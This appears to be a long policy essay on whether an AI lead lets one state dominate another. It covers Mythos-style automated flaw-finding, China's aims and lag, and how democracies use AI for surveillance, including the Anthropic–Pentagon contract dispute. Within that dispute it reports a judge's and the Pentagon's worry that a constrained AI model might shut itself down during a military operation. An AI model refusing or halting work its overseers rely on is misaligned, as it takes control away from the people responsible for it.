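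Treating AI advantage as a single lead overstates the chance that one state could dominate others. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that a Chinese lead would put projects associated with the CCP in a position to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that democracies need AI for their defence but objects that a state with a better model would still have to find the minerals, make the parts, run the factories and train the units to field drones. Bauschard proposes asking whether an advantage works reliably outside benchmarks, can defeat the other side's countermeasures, and will survive the next model release.

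In the drone example, an AI lead of the same length could also give China considerably more military power than it would give the United States. China already makes most of the world's commercial drones, so better AI would add to an existing strength. An American lead would first have to make up for a weakness in manufacturing.

Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's top policy official under President Biden, argues in Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that a lead in one domain of AI doesn't automatically carry over to others. The domains he distinguishes are the most capable models, the chips and data centres that run them, the technologies and standards that other countries adopt, and the use of AI in robots, factories, vehicles and weapons. American firms control about 70% of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms about 10%, which lets the Americans train larger models and serve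 more customers. But Kahl considers the difference between the best American and Chinese models already marginal for routine work, such as translating documents or answering customers' questions. Chinese companies could therefore gain ground by selling slightly weaker but cheaper AI around the world and by building it into machines.

Kahl concludes that the most likely result is "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", with two AI powers that are strong in different areas and neither able to win outright. The United States would have to prepare for a long competition with China and work with it on the risks they share. He and Jim Mitre made part of this case earlier in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, where they count at least five races with China, including races to bring AI into the economy and into national security agencies, and argue that reaching the frontier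 first won't be enough.

One domain could decide the rest if, as Anthropic expects, the best models also drive adoption and exports. If AI became good enough to design better robots, chips and factories and to organise their production, Kahl's separate domains would start to merge, and the country with the best models might lead in all of them. Kahl and Anthropic therefore disagree largely about how far and how fast AI will improve. Anthropic partly agrees with Kahl, accepting that faster adoption and cheaper exports could outweigh having worse models. Wang thinks China might do better once compute stops being the main bottleneck, unless the United States builds more power plants and revives its manufacturing.

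Kahl's view fits the evidence better so far. American companies have had the best models throughout the recent boom, and this has given the US government no visible power to dictate to the Chinese government. But these models have been much weaker than the ones Amodei has in mind, and Kahl was writing three months before Claude Mythos Preview appeared.

### Eight months with a machine that finds flaws

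A short lead in AI probably matters most in cyberattacks, because attackers need few people and can copy their tools instantly. Suppose one state has an AI system that finds flaws in software and writes the code to exploit them, and its rival gets an equally good one eight months later. What would have to be true for those eight months to give the first state lasting power?

Some of the evidence on this question comes from Anthropic's model Mythos. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had used the model to find thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in an operating system with a reputation for security, was 27 years old. Anthropic held the model back from the public and, through Project Glasswing, gave it to about 50 organisations to secure important software. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project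 Glasswing* (2026), it added about 150 more organisations in June.

Anthropic's paper on 2028 argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the CCP would have had first access to it and could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. Ding finds this partly valid because China has rules on reporting software vulnerabilities to the government, though it is unclear whether they would apply to an AI lab. Chinese officials have a similar worry about American models. In September, Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, named Mythos as a risk to the country's infrastructure, though he didn't claim that anyone had used it against China (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*).

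First, the monopoly has to last. Anthropic's was short. By early May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in two of ten attempts, compared with three for Anthropic's Mythos, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). But OpenAI is American too, so the country's lead lasted longer. In July, the British institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It completed the same attack once in ten attempts, according to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a separate test on 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never produced the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, while the best American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. At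 the end of October, another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, still trailed the leaders, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Eight months is therefore a realistic figure for the example.

The flaws also have to stay unpatched, and many do. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had counted 37,966 possible flaws that its Claude models had found in open-source software. It had reported 5,087 of them to maintainers and knew of 629 patches, about one for every eight reports. Finding flaws is now easier than checking, reporting and fixing them, which people still have to do. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that some maintainers asked the company to slow down. Organisations with their own engineers do better. Mozilla, for example, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos.

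Anthropic's numbers probably overstate the danger somewhat. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), an analysis for the security firm VulnCheck, examines Anthropic's public ledger. Among findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical severity, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Anthropic's dashboard also reported 421 patches when the ledger showed 202. Even so, a hostile state with a similar list would have had months to exploit thousands of real flaws.

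Slow patching also helps the state that is behind, however. If a flaw is still open after eight months, the rival can exploit it too once it has a similar model. The two sides also run much of the same software, so if the leading state reports a flaw to let its own companies fix it, the fix usually reaches its rival too. If it keeps the flaw secret, its own hospitals and power stations remain exposed. It could report some flaws and hoard others, or quietly protect its most sensitive systems, but it can't secure its whole economy and still keep every flaw for use in attacks.

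Next, the state has to use the flaws to gain access that lasts after they are patched. The simulated attacks are only partial evidence that AI can do this, since the test network had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. A real intruder would have to plant hidden ways back in that the rival would not find even after it got an equally capable system. Stolen secrets are more durable, because a country that copied its rival's weapons designs or model weights during the eight months would keep them even if it later lost access.

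A state with access to its rival's systems would still have to use that access to make the rival obey. It could threaten to shut down the rival's power grid, but the rival would then know where to look for the intrusion, and carrying out the threat would invite retaliation, possibly with missiles. Eight months of superior hacking could be very valuable at the start of a war, or to a government that only wanted to spy. To achieve lasting domination, the leading state would need a better model each time the rival caught up.

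Whether a state could use a lead in AI to keep exploiting software flaws depends on how many flaws there are to find, as well as on the pace of AI. Anthropic expects that developers will eventually use models like Mythos to catch mistakes before they release their software. If they do, the leading state would find less to exploit with each new model, and a constant lead of eight months would give it less of an advantage over time. But if new software kept introducing flaws that only the latest models could find, the leading state would keep finding flaws to exploit for as long as it stayed ahead.

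## What China is trying to do with AI, and how far behind it is

Premise 3 is that an authoritarian state could take the lead in AI and is trying to. China's leaders have said for years that they want the country to lead the world in AI, so in a broad sense they are trying. But many American proponents mean something narrower, a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and there is little evidence that the Chinese government has joined one. Estimates from 2026 mostly put the best Chinese models two to nine months behind the best American ones, and China has far less compute to catch up with.

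### What the Chinese government wants from AI

The AI+ Initiative, which doesn't mention AGI, resembles Internet+, a 2015 programme for spreading the internet through Chinese industry. According to Transformer, the AI+ Initiative's most urgent aims are to boost the economy and address the country's demographic problems. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 does promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer takes this cautious wording to mean that the government hasn't committed to any particular approach. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so officials who use it may be thinking of software with many uses rather than a machine that can do whatever people can.

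China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. A government that thinks of AI this way will probably care more about how widely people use it than about who has the best model. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told Transformer that the CCP has long asked what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now. Consistent with this, the government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's compute, which a state-led push for AGI would need.

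The CCP's political goals include staying in control. In *Shooting the Suns*, Bequelin (2026) argues that China's approach to AI reflects both the role of science in rescuing the country from foreign aggression and internal collapse, and an authoritarian state's need to control a fast-changing society. He thinks talk of a race obscures both. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) describes a government that worries less about rogue AI than about people using AI to tear society apart. Such a government might have no interest in AGI and still want much better surveillance and censorship.

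China could have a secret programme that its public plans don't mention, as the United States did with the Manhattan Project. But a secret project at the frontier would need huge numbers of chips, and the Chinese government has not behaved as if it wanted every chip it could get. After the US government allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China, Chinese companies had to get their own government's approval to buy it. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* notes that remarks by the US commerce secretary in 2026 suggested Nvidia had not yet sold any. Requiring approval is odd if the government is racing to AGI, but it makes sense if the government wants to build up China's own chip industry.

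### What the companies want

Some Chinese companies do say they are aiming for AGI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all stated this ambition, but Transformer points out that Chinese labs invest only a fraction of what Western ones do. Zhipu raised around $2 billion from its funding rounds and stock market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. (Zhipu is a start-up, and Alibaba could afford far more.)

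Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, calls the Chinese "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled" in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026). He means that they consider AI a transformative technology and want it in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices, but few of them treat AGI as the overriding goal. Graham Webster, a Stanford researcher, told Transformer that Americans tell a heroic story about one lab achieving AGI and opening a new era, and he finds little of this in Chinese discussion. Several prominent Chinese scientists also doubt the American method, including Zhu Songchun, who leads a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner. Both believe that true AGI would need a body to act in the physical world.

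Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, gives a more practical explanation. Chinese labs have fewer advanced chips and less money, so it would make little sense for them to rely entirely on scale. China's strengths are its industry, sector-specific data and many mid-level engineers, which all favour spreading AI widely. This explanation is plausible, but it implies that China's intentions depend partly on its resources. More Chinese labs might decide to race if they had as many chips as American labs.

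### A "dangerous fiction"?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who works on AI risk and governance, has taken the case against premise 3 furthest. *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, his 2025 essay with Kristy Loke in The Wire China, argued that most of China's influential policy advisers didn't think AGI was imminent and that there was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. It argued that the real race was between American companies, which used fear of Chinese AGI to justify it.

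His paper "Most dangerous fiction" goes further, concluding that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). An early example came in 2017, when Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions in public money to match it, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

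On this view, the fiction is dangerous because it could come true. If American leaders believe they are in a race for dominance, they will say so in public and restrict what China can buy. Chinese leaders may then conclude that the United States means to dominate them, and put the state's resources into reaching AGI first. Rendall and his co-authors agree that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold. In the Brookings discussion, David Edelman, a former White House official, asks whether American restrictions and statements have already strengthened the economic nationalists in Beijing, and adds that we may never know.

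There is a good deal of evidence on the other side:

- In October 2018, Xi Jinping ordered China to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies", according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025).
- In April 2025 he told a Politburo meeting that China should "secure a competitive edge in AI", as Wong (2025), in *Beware the hubris of an AI narrative centred on the US and China*, recounts from the official summary. The summary didn't name the United States.
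- Chinese military strategists see "intelligentization", the building of AI into their forces, as the way to catch up with the US military and eventually surpass it, according to Anthropic. The military is buying DeepSeek models for cyberattacks as well as for coordinating drones.
- *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a one-trillion-yuan investment announcement by the Bank of China, which is state-owned, and a Reuters report that the government told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States.

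This evidence shows that the Chinese government wants to lead in AI, wants to use it in war and regards its AI experts as strategic assets. It doesn't show that the government is trying to reach AGI before anyone else, or that it expects a decisive strategic advantage from doing so. Ó hÉigeartaigh's thesis is therefore a strong objection to Aschenbrenner's version of premise 3, in which the CCP recognises the importance of AGI and races to build it. It is a much weaker objection to Anthropic's version, which describes a continuing contest for advantage with no end point.

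China adopted its goal of AI leadership in 2017, and Anthropic notes that China's big programmes to build a chip industry began years before the American export controls. These ambitions came before American talk of a race, so that talk can't have created them, though it could still turn them towards AGI.

The critics are also less independent of each other than they look. Transformer's article draws on a paper that the article's author and editor wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Rendall and his co-authors rely on Ó hÉigeartaigh's work for the same point. The official plans are better evidence than the number of people who interpret them the same way.

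### Is "China" one actor?

A related objection is that Western debate treats a country of 1.4 billion people as a single-minded enemy. The industry doesn't look single-minded. Graylin, who spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, describes labs that compete with one another to survive. He says neither government had much idea of what DeepSeek was doing before it became famous in January 2025. Chinese companies also had different commercial reasons for publishing their models. Alibaba wanted cloud customers, for instance, while DeepSeek wanted to attract researchers. But Graylin accepts that the state can direct these companies when it thinks vital interests are at stake, and that it recently pushed some leading labs to adapt their models to Chinese chips before release. This power matters more for the authoritarian-misuse argument than whether the companies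 normally cooperate.

Earlier critics of the arms-race story mostly worried about its effects on diplomacy and AI safety. Kerry McInerney, a researcher on AI and race, makes the more serious charge that the story is racialised. McInerney calls it "Yellow Techno-Peril", after the "yellow peril", an old racist fantasy in which Asian masses threaten Western civilisation. McInerney argues that talk of a clash between civilisations makes Chinese technology seem sinister because it is Chinese, however it is used. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a review of academic and policy writing, finds that the cold-war framing comes largely from securitisation, in which officials and commentators present AI as a matter of national security and ideological rivalry. The critics it covers add that the framing exaggerates China's abilities and serves commercial interests. A later anthology from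 Cambridge researchers, the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), challenges the idea of a two-power arms race.

The usual reply is that people can judge a government's conduct without being hostile to its people. Anthropic says it deeply respects the Chinese people and is concerned about any powerful authoritarian system that has frontier AI. This is a good answer when the claim is about something the government has done. The main victims of surveillance in Xinjiang are Chinese citizens, and the same evidence would count against any other government that treated people this way. Amodei also ranks democracies as the second most likely abusers of AI, which suggests a standard that applies to more than one country.

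People who say that "China" must not win often lump together the CCP, a start-up selling chatbots and a Chinese graduate student in California. This is unfair to the student, and it leads to bad predictions because the three want different things. Sheehan warns that the longer policymakers think in terms of a race to AGI, the less realistic their picture of China's priorities will become.

### How many months behind?

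Edelman says China is three months, six months or 18 months behind, depending on whom you ask. Two of the better-informed guesses come from Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic and Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy. They spoke on a podcast from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, soon after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026. The table lists their guesses with other estimates from 2026, including the British AI Security Institute's comparison of hacking skills.

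| Who | When | American lead | What they compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graylin | Spring 2026 | 2 to 3 months | Best models overall |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | "At least several months" | Best models overall |
| AI Security Institute | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | Hacking, with open-weight models only |
| Baker of OpenAI | Summer 2026 | About 6 months | Best models overall |
| Chhabra of Anthropic | Summer 2026 | 6 to 9 months | Best models overall |

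Only the institute's figure comes from an independent body that tested the models itself. But it covers only open-weight models, and Anthropic reports that Chinese labs have begun to keep their best models to themselves, so the true Chinese lag in hacking could be shorter. It could also be longer, since American companies sometimes hold back their strongest models, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

Graylin's estimate is probably too low for the hardest tasks. He points out that the Chinese models released around Lunar New Year scored within a few percent of the leading American ones at about a tenth of the price, and that in April four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, where developers rent models, were Chinese. But people often choose a model because it is cheap, and a gap of a few percent on a test where every good model scores near the maximum can hide a large difference in ability.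 In the British and American institutes' tests, for example, Kimi K3 came fairly close to the best American models of the spring on the simulated network attack but fell far behind them on browser exploits. The newer GLM-5.3 still trailed the leaders on cyberattacks in late October.

The American lead also varies with the timing of model releases. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian foreign policy institute oiip, compares the lead to a rubber band, because American companies pull ahead with a new model and open-source developers close the gap within months. An estimate made the week after a big American release will be larger than one made the week before.

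Anthropic has an interest in reporting a large lead, which impresses customers, but also a small one, which helps persuade the government to tighten controls. Chhabra also claims that the lead would be around 18 months if Chinese labs didn't distil American models. That claim clearly supports the policies his company wants, and it is hard to check because no one can observe how the Chinese industry would have developed without distillation. Baker agrees that distillation helps Chinese labs, but thinks they would have very capable models anyway.

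### The gap in computing power

China is much further behind in compute than in models. Anthropic's paper cites two outside studies of the compute gap. In the first, which analyzes Huawei's and Nvidia's product plans, Huawei's chips amount to 4% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027. In the second, American compute is roughly 11 times that of China's AI sector, but only if the US government tightens its controls.

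The 4% figure compares Huawei's output with that of one American company, which has customers all over the world, so it doesn't show a 25-fold American advantage. It leaves out other Chinese chipmakers, as well as the American chips that Chinese labs have bought, smuggled or rented in foreign data centres. It also leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Kahl's figures, in which American companies have about seven times as much compute as Chinese ones, are a better guide to what each side can use now. Huawei's output is more useful for judging what China could do if it had to rely on its own chips.

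Chinese labs are only about six months behind despite having much less compute, partly because they can copy much of the leaders' work, which takes fewer resources than doing it first. China also has plenty of talent. Graylin says about half of the world's AI researchers were born and educated there. Chan adds that Chinese labs have learned to get more out of each chip, and that Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them together.

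The shortage is more obvious when labs have to serve customers. Chhabra says the developers of GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 struggled to meet demand soon after release, and heads of Chinese labs have complained about a lack of compute. Electricity is less of a problem, since Chhabra estimates that China is adding seven to eight times as much energy capacity as the United States.

Chan thinks Chinese labs have no chance of matching American spending on research and experiments with software, but he expects faster innovation in China in robots, drones and self-driving vehicles. Anthropic goes further and argues that an advantage in compute compounds as labs use it to develop better algorithms. If that is right, the American lead should grow as Huawei falls further behind Nvidia. But up to the summer of 2026 that lead had been shrinking, at least in the British institute's tests of hacking, so events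 have not yet supported Anthropic's forecast.

### Why following closely may be enough

For many kinds of misuse, it hardly matters whether China is trying to be first. The local police forces that bought facial recognition after protests needed a product that worked, and Chinese companies were selling one. The military's drone programme uses models that DeepSeek developed commercially. Last year's model is also good enough for censorship. If Chinese labs stay six months behind American companies, their government will get nearly everything those companies invent after that delay, even if the labs have no grand plan for AGI.

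Even some critics of the race story accept part of this. Chan says that talk of a race "flattens everything", but he wants the United States to keep its lead in cyber capabilities and thinks it would be bad for the United States if China had a model like Mythos first. China's intentions could also change faster than its capacity. Its government could decide within weeks to pool its compute and pursue AGI, but building an advanced chip industry takes many years.

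China's intentions matter more when people use premise 3 to argue for speed. If the Chinese government were racing to build AGI, an American delay of six months could give it the lead. If Chinese labs are mostly following, the United States has more time, and a slower American pace would give them less to copy. Planning around capacity alone also creates what Rendall and his co-authors describe as a security dilemma, in which each state's precautions look like threats to the other. If the United States treats everything China could do as something China intends to do, it gives Chinese planners a reason to treat American capabilities, which are greater, the same way.

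## Would democratic governments use the same tools better?

Premise 4 is that democracies would use a lead in AI acceptably. To justify Western policy, it has to compare an American lead with a Chinese one, because showing that a Chinese lead would be bad doesn't show that an American lead would be much better. Suppose a policy lowers the chance of a Chinese lead by ten percentage points and raises the chance of an American lead by the same amount. The policy's expected benefit is a tenth of the difference between how bad the two leads would be. Anyone who thinks this difference is half as large as proponents believe should value the policy only half as much.

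Democratic governments would probably use the same tools better, but that depends on who governs each country when AI becomes powerful enough to matter, which may be several elections from now. It also depends on the policies themselves, since a measure that keeps the United States ahead by giving the president more power over AI companies could make an American lead more dangerous.

### Courts, elections and leaks

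In a democracy, opposition parties can win elections, judges can overrule ministers and journalists can publish secrets. Carter and Carter found that Huawei technology increased repression in autocracies but not in democracies, which suggests that these checks matter. American history suggests the same, though correction has been slow. From 1956 to 1971 the FBI ran a secret programme, COINTELPRO, to spy on and disrupt civil rights groups, anti-war campaigners and other political organisations. It ended after activists burgled an FBI office and sent the files to newspapers. A Senate inquiry followed, and in 1978 Congress required a special court's approval for national security wiretaps inside the country. The National Security Agency began collecting Americans' phone records in bulk in 2001. Edward Snowden, a contractor, exposed this in 2013, and Congress ended it two years later.

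Both programmes lasted about 15 years, and both ended only after someone got hold of the documents. AI could make such exposure less likely, because a democratic government that automates surveillance needs fewer analysts, any of whom might leak documents as Snowden did. If the AI also helped those in office to stay there, exposure after 15 years might come too late to remove them.

Some democracies are also weakening. Freedom House, which rates countries' political rights, downgraded Hungary from "free" to "partly free" in 2019, nine years after Viktor Orbán returned to power. A country could therefore gain a lead in AI as a healthy democracy and no longer be one by the time the lead ended. China could in principle become freer over the same period, but the CCP shows no sign of allowing it.

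### Amodei's rule and some hard cases

Amodei takes these dangers more seriously than most proponents do. His January essay ranks democracies second only to the CCP as likely abusers of AI, taking into account access to the technology, existing political power and any history of repression. It puts AI companies last, and Amodei admits that including them is awkward for the head of one. These companies control data centres and understand the models best, and some reach hundreds of millions of people, whom they could try to brainwash. He has an obvious interest in ranking them last, but they lack the armies and police that governments have.

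He argues that democracies must not use AI in ways that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He therefore considers mass surveillance of a country's own people and mass propaganda entirely illegitimate. He would allow fully autonomous weapons and AI strategic advice, with safeguards, because democracies need them for defence. He suggests that branches of government other than the executive may have to oversee such weapons, because a handful of people could operate a drone army.

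The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution limits surveillance by forbidding unreasonable searches, but Amodei points out that it would probably not be unconstitutional for the government to record all conversations in public places. Until recently nobody could have sorted through so many recordings, but AI could transcribe them all and work out the attitudes and loyalties of most citizens.

Amodei's reading of the law is plausible but not certain. The Supreme Court has long held that the Fourth Amendment doesn't protect what people knowingly expose to the public. But in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it decided that police generally need a warrant to get a week of someone's phone location records from the phone company, because the full record reveals far more than any single sighting. A court might treat a city's worth of recorded conversations the same way. Yet government agencies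 have avoided the warrant requirement by buying location data from commercial brokers. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator in 2021 that it did this without warrants. Amodei's rule would forbid using AI to turn such data into files on the whole population even if a court would allow it, so he wants new legislation, or even a constitutional amendment.

Amodei's rule is less helpful for foreigners because it covers surveillance only at home. A government can spy on another country's whole population while remaining democratic at home. A Brazilian can't vote in American elections and has little protection from the Fourth Amendment. So most of the reasons for expecting a democracy to behave better apply mainly to its own citizens, and Americans are about 4% of the world's population.

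The rule also governs uses, but equipment outlasts the government that bought it. A swarm of armed drones might be legitimate for defending Taiwan, but the next president would inherit it. Who can give orders to weapons that could also be turned on the population matters more than what those weapons were built for.

### Anthropic against the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the US government disagreed over who sets these limits. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary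 Judgment* (2026).

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. These don't quite match Amodei's two absolute prohibitions, since the contract had no specific restriction on propaganda. Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was largely practical, because Claude wasn't yet reliable enough and mistakes could be grave. On surveillance, Amodei told the Pentagon that AI made possible things that existing law was not written to address. The public recordings are an example, since a contract for all lawful uses permits them if they are lawful.

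On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He also gave the company three days to agree, saying he would otherwise designate it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designation followed in early March under two laws.

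Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, which reached opposite results.

| | Federal court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Procurement statute known as section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product to deny its function |
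| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
| Main finding | Unlawful retaliation for criticism | Reasonable response to a refused contract term |

The government's best argument is about who should control military operations. Hegseth said Anthropic was trying to seize a veto over them. As evidence, the Pentagon cited a December 2025 meeting at which, by its account, Anthropic's leaders said officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Emil Michael, the official who wrote the case for the designation, also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Media reports linked the questions to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon the company had no objection.

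*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) makes the more moderate version of the government's case, arguing that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty. Thayer's employer, the America First Policy Institute, is close to the administration, and Thayer filed a brief on the administration's side. But someone who doesn't admire the administration could still accept the argument, since nobody elected Amodei and his own company has written that elected governments should be responsible for the technology's rules.

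Anthropic replied that it had never objected to a particular operation and that the Pentagon was free to buy from someone else. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. The company also had no way to enforce its terms, because it couldn't see what the Pentagon typed into Claude or change the model once the Pentagon was running it. Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude down during a military operation. The government later dropped that claim and argued that Anthropic might sabotage a future version.

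Lin didn't believe that the government feared sabotage. The Pentagon had prepared its four-page justification one business day after Hegseth ordered the designation. The day after the designation was signed, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Hegseth had threatened to declare Claude essential to national security only days before he declared it a threat. In April, agencies began planning to use Anthropic's newer model, Mythos. Government lawyers also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Their only remaining claim was that Anthropic couldn't be trusted because it had publicly criticised the Pentagon. Lin ruled that the designation was punishment for protected speech. She also blocked the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

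The appeals court had been more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing a company's financial losses against judicial interference in military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Neomi Rao called AI "a fundamental black box" during oral argument in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

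Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion in September accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but held that the 2018 law doesn't require a bad motive. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the opinion at length, reports that the majority also found no link between the exclusion and Anthropic's campaigning for AI regulation. Katsas raised the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained AI models shutting down and causing military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

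Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law targeted deliberate subversion, whereas Anthropic had openly enforced restrictions that the government disliked. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words describe a different kind of threat.

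On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November, and Morse expects the full court to agree to hear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its systems and from its contractors' work for the Pentagon, but Lin's ruling still stops it from forbidding those contractors all dealings with Anthropic. The government separately restricted Anthropic's most advanced models in June.

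The dispute supports premise 4 in one respect. Anthropic sued the defence department during a war, published its reasons and won in one of two courts. It is hard to imagine DeepSeek doing this in Beijing. But the government also tried to cut off a large part of Anthropic's business because the company wouldn't drop two limits, one of them on surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon's demand for the right to every lawful use leaves the law, with its gaps, as the only limit, though it doesn't prove that the Pentagon planned mass surveillance. Anthropic's terms were never a strong safeguard, because they relied on the customer's honesty and a competitor could offer looser ones. Legislation, which Amodei prefers, would bind every supplier and wouldn't put a company in charge of the limits.

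### Surveillance that democracies already carry out

Immigration enforcement shows how a democratic government uses such tools when the law gives it wide discretion. Palantir, an American data-analysis company, has supplied case-management software to US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) since 2014. In April 2025 ICE gave Palantir a contract of about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system that helps officials choose whom to deport and track who has left. In January 2026 the news site 404 Media reported that another Palantir tool maps potential targets, opens a file on each person and scores how likely their address is to be current. Some of the addresses came from the federal health department. Palantir says its customers decide how to use their data.

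Amodei's rule doesn't give a clear answer here. Every country enforces immigration law, and Trump campaigned on mass deportation and won. But a system that combines health and police records to find people at home looks much like what the Chinese police have built, though its purpose is different. Most of the people it targets can't vote, so elections do little to protect them.

A clearer case involves political opinions. In March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department would use AI to search foreign students' social media accounts for apparent support for Hamas and cancel their visas. That September a federal judge ruled that the wider policy of deporting non-citizens for pro-Palestinian speech violated the First Amendment. Correction took months rather than 15 years, partly because the government had announced what it was doing. A secret programme would probably take longer to correct.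 The civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT (2026) supported Anthropic in the appeals court by describing how much data the Pentagon and other agencies collect and the danger of applying AI to it.

The European Union has written some limits into law. Since February 2025, Article 5 of its AI Act has banned social scoring (rating people on their behaviour or character in ways that lead to unjustified treatment), predicting crimes from a person's profile alone, and building facial-recognition databases by scraping photos from the internet. It also bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions:

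- searching for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- preventing a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to someone's life or safety;
- finding suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

A country that wants to use the exceptions must first pass its own law. Police then need approval from a judge or an independent authority, although in an emergency they can start first and apply for approval within 24 hours. The Act regulates later searches of recorded footage more tightly but does not ban them. None of the Act applies to military, defence or national security uses, so it would not have settled a dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

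Hungary tested these limits in March 2025, when its parliament allowed the authorities to ban Pride marches and use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Many lawyers thought this broke Article 5, since attending a march is nothing like the crimes it lists. Large crowds marched in Budapest that June anyway, and police later said they would not punish the participants. The turnout is an encouraging sign of people's willingness to resist, but the law did not stop a member government from adopting the measure.

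### Coups that need few people

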